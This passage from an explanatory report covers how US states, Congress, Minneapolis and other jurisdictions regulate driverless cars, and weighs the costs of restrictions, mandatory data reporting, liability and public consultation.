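The closures would have to differ, since driving through the same one 3,000 times would prove very little. Traffic breaks are much rarer than closures, so Waymo would probably have to stage some with the Highway Patrol and simulate the rest. With even a rough target, Waymo would know what it had to do, and officials would find it harder to leave the freeways closed out of caution or to reopen them under pressure.

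### Congress and the states

A federal law could take some of these powers away from the states. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of driverless cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the bill and unions resisted it. In February a House panel advanced it 12 to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat and one of the bill's two original sponsors, had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

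The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would require a company to have a safety case before it could sell or introduce a driverless car. It would have to explain how the car detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and how it complies with traffic law. NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not have to approve it. A description of how the company manages safety and monitors its cars in use would be optional, which is odd given what investigators found at Uber.

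The bill's most useful provision may be the requirement that companies report their miles every quarter as well as their crashes, which would finally let outsiders calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox. The requirement would expire after five years unless NHTSA extended it by two. States could see the federal crash data but could no longer require companies to send them separate crash reports.

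The effect on state powers is much harder to predict. A state or city could not prohibit, "in whole or in part", a manufacturer with a safety case from selling its system or introducing it into interstate commerce. States would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance rules and congestion management. They could also still regulate how vehicles operate, but only in ways "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated driving system.

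California's freeway order concerns only performance, so Waymo could argue that the bill would forbid it. California could reply that closing a freeway does not stop anyone from selling a car, and that staying out of a coned-off lane is a matter of traffic law. Smith lists a dozen such questions about the bill, including whether a state could still require an attentive human in every vehicle, and expects years of litigation. He would rather Congress gave NHTSA the money and instructions to regulate driving software properly. Many states would then gladly defer to the agency.

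Supporters of a single national rule also have a reasonable complaint, because a company that expands to 20 states may face 20 sets of permits and reports. In July, NHTSA started a three-year, $5 million project with an industry standards group to prepare performance standards that could replace the differing state rules. But the Eno Center notes that only Congress can override the states.

Congress is unlikely to do so soon. The House transportation committee left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the large transport bill it passed in May, though that bill would require a safety case for driverless lorries and let a federal agency override stricter state laws on them. After the Democrats won the November midterms, campaigners asked them to abandon the bill, arguing in part that it would allow the rapid release of untested vehicles. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous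 New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, has said he will not start from scratch. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the SELF DRIVE Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Fischer notes that the September strategy leaves the division of authority unchanged, so the states keep their powers for now. Fischer also notes that the department regards a traffic violation as possible evidence of a defect. A police officer who sees a Waymo illegally pass a school bus may therefore help build a federal recall case.

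### Minneapolis and other places

How far a city can regulate driverless cars depends on its state. Minnesota has no law on them, so members of the Minneapolis City Council tried to write a local one before Waymo had carried any passengers there. In *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, Rogelberg (2026) describes the proposal, which would require a licensed driver aboard every self-driving car as a "safety monitor". The monitor would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator and earn at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027.

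The council passed a version of it, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, calling it a back-door ban. On October 15, 2026, seven members voted to override the veto, two fewer than they needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Five voted against, as CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports. Supporters have promised to try again.

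The monitor would address some of their reasons better than others. It is a rather weak safety measure. Uber's car in Tempe had a monitor too, and automation complacency grows as the software improves, so the rule would work least well for the best cars. But in an emergency, a monitor could still move a stuck car or talk to a firefighter.

The rule makes much more sense as protection for jobs. Its supporters wanted to save thousands of rideshare jobs, and a robotaxi with a paid driver inside doesn't cut labour costs. Hardly any company would run a service on those terms, so Frey and Waymo were right that the rule would amount to a ban.

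The remaining argument was about control. Council member Robin Wonsley wanted rules that "put workers and local government in the driver's seat", a demand that does not depend on the cars' crash record.

The mixture is different in California, where cities cannot refuse a company that has state permits. In September San Diego's council could only call for more safeguards, after months of reports that robotaxis were getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). San Francisco has taken its complaints about the power cut and traffic jams on July 4 to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Most of these complaints are about particular failures, which a company could correct, and they have had some effect. NHTSA wrote to the companies in August, urging them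 to deal better with emergency crews, and a Californian congressman has introduced a bill to require it.

In 2025, Boston councillors proposed that the city study driverless cars before allowing a commercial service and require a human safety operator in every car. New York State's law was written for cars with someone at the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to allow robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the proposal in February 2026 while unions campaigned to limit the fleets. Drivers' unions also argue that the cars cannot cope with severe weather and disrupted traffic. This safety claim could be tested with data from snowy cities.

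British Columbia went furthest, banning every vehicle at Level 3 or above from its public roads in April 2024, whatever the company's record. Offenders can be fined or jailed. No robotaxi service was running there, so no local crash can have prompted the ban.

None of these places acted mainly because of a notorious accident on its own streets, which does not fit well with the argument that accidents lead to halts. A state or city that never lets a company in may hinder its expansion more than a regulator that stops it after a failure.

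### The cost of saying no

Supporters of driverless cars reply that these decisions injure people whom nobody will ever identify. Waymo's estimate of 3.1 injury crashes avoided per million miles allows a rough figure for Minneapolis. A fleet of 200 cars (an invented size), each driving as far as Waymo's cars did in February, would cover about 14 million miles a year. Keeping it out would then lead to

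14 × 3.1 ≈ 43 more injury crashes a year.

At the national average rate, human drivers would kill someone about once every six or seven years over those miles, so the immediate loss is mainly in injuries. The figure of 43 is a forecast, because Waymo's published record includes no city with winters like Minnesota's. The figure also assumes that every robotaxi trip would replace a drive by a person.

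If driverless cars were blocked, some disabled people would lose a way to avoid discrimination by drivers, as well as a safer ride. In a survey of blind and partially sighted people that Smith cites, 60% of those who mainly used ride-hailing reported discrimination, and drivers routinely leave passengers with guide dogs at the kerb. A driverless car has no driver to turn away a guide dog, but it also has no one to secure a wheelchair, so it would have to be designed to do that. Disabled people who spoke at a hearing in Washington, DC, in July disagreed about a bill to allow the cars.

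The supporters' best point is that officials will tend to err on the side of refusal unless somebody estimates and publishes the harm from both acting too soon and waiting too long. A regulator who reopens a freeway to driverless cars too soon may have to explain a construction worker's death on television. If the regulator keeps it closed to them for too long, some passengers will crash in ordinary cars, but nobody will connect those crashes with the closure.

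### What the proposed remedies would cost

The most obvious remedy is to restrict the cars only in the conditions where they fail. In the invented fleet above, leaving work zones to human drivers would cut the total from 200 crashes to 160. Closing all freeways to the cars would raise it to 230, because human drivers would have 80 crashes on freeways outside work zones, compared with the fleet's 10. A restriction can therefore save lives or lead to more deaths, depending on how closely it matches the fault.

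A restriction that closely matches the problem is also expensive. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise a work zone, so an order to avoid work zones would have been useless without a reliable list of them. Highway agencies and contractors would have to report every closure promptly, at public expense. The federal strategy includes a project to share such data in real time. That project would not help with traffic breaks, which can begin within minutes. Limiting the roads or weather in which cars could drive would not have addressed Cruise's main offence, which was failing to disclose what its car had done.

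Independent investigation has a better record. Reviews by foreign regulators helped the Boeing 737 MAX return to service, and the National Transportation Safety Board found the management failures behind the Tempe crash. Britain's Act also creates an investigation function. The main drawback is delay. The board took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, and a small company that had to stay off the road that long could run out of money. Regulators would need to act on early findings and revise them later.

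Investigators also need another agency to enforce their recommendations, because the board cannot require changes itself. After the Cruise crash, Smith assumed that every company would make its cars able to detect a person underneath. Waymo's cars then killed a cat and later a dog, in circumstances that suggested Waymo had not done so.

Requiring companies to report safety data would probably give the most safety for the least money, because they already know how far their cars drive. Britain's Act requires companies to collect and share this data, according to PACTS (2024), a parliamentary advisory group on transport safety. Companies will object that rivals could learn from the details, and Smith worries that governments could use the cars to get information about people that would normally require a warrant. Mileage and crash reports raise this privacy concern much less than camera footage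 does. Cruise filed a false report despite having a duty to report, but that duty gave prosecutors grounds to charge the company.

Making the company legally responsible as the driver would give it a reason to prevent failures that no regulator has thought of. Britain is moving towards a system, described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, in which a company will answer for how each authorised car drives. When nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator will also have to handle breakdowns and keep the car roadworthy. In the United States, Cruise's penalties were too small to deter anyone, given how much GM spent on the company. The $243 million verdict against Tesla was large enough, but the victims nearly failed to win it. They could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts send disputes to private arbitration.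 Tesla also insisted for years that it did not have key crash data, until an independent expert recovered them from the car.

A careful company could afford ordinary claims. If each of Waymo's 183 injury crashes cost $100,000 (an invented average) and Waymo paid for all of them, including those other drivers caused, it would pay about 7 cents a mile. One verdict like Tesla's, spread over the same 271.3 million miles, would add 90 cents a mile. A smaller company might not survive one such verdict, so strict liability could leave Waymo with fewer competitors.

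Public consultation takes the longest. Britain passed its Act in May 2024 and took comments on the draft principles until September 9, 2026. The final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The delay probably leads to few extra deaths at first. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads, and if cars with half the human death rate drove 1% of the miles, they would prevent about eight of those deaths. Many more people would die if a slow start also postponed the time when such cars drove most of the miles.

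The government learned from six workshops that people moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it required better driving than average. Another British study, by DG Cities, found that a higher standard could win considerably more public support, but the department kept the careful and competent standard. If people come to think their answers make no difference, consultation may leave them more resentful, as many Europeans were about genetically modified food.

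Safety rules won't satisfy taxi drivers who expect to lose their living, so a bill in Washington, DC, addresses job losses separately. It would allow driverless services under permits, tax them by the mile, and divide the money between a fund for workers and public transport. Passengers would presumably bear part of the tax. Industry representatives at the July hearing generally supported the bill but objected to the tax and the limits on the number of cars.
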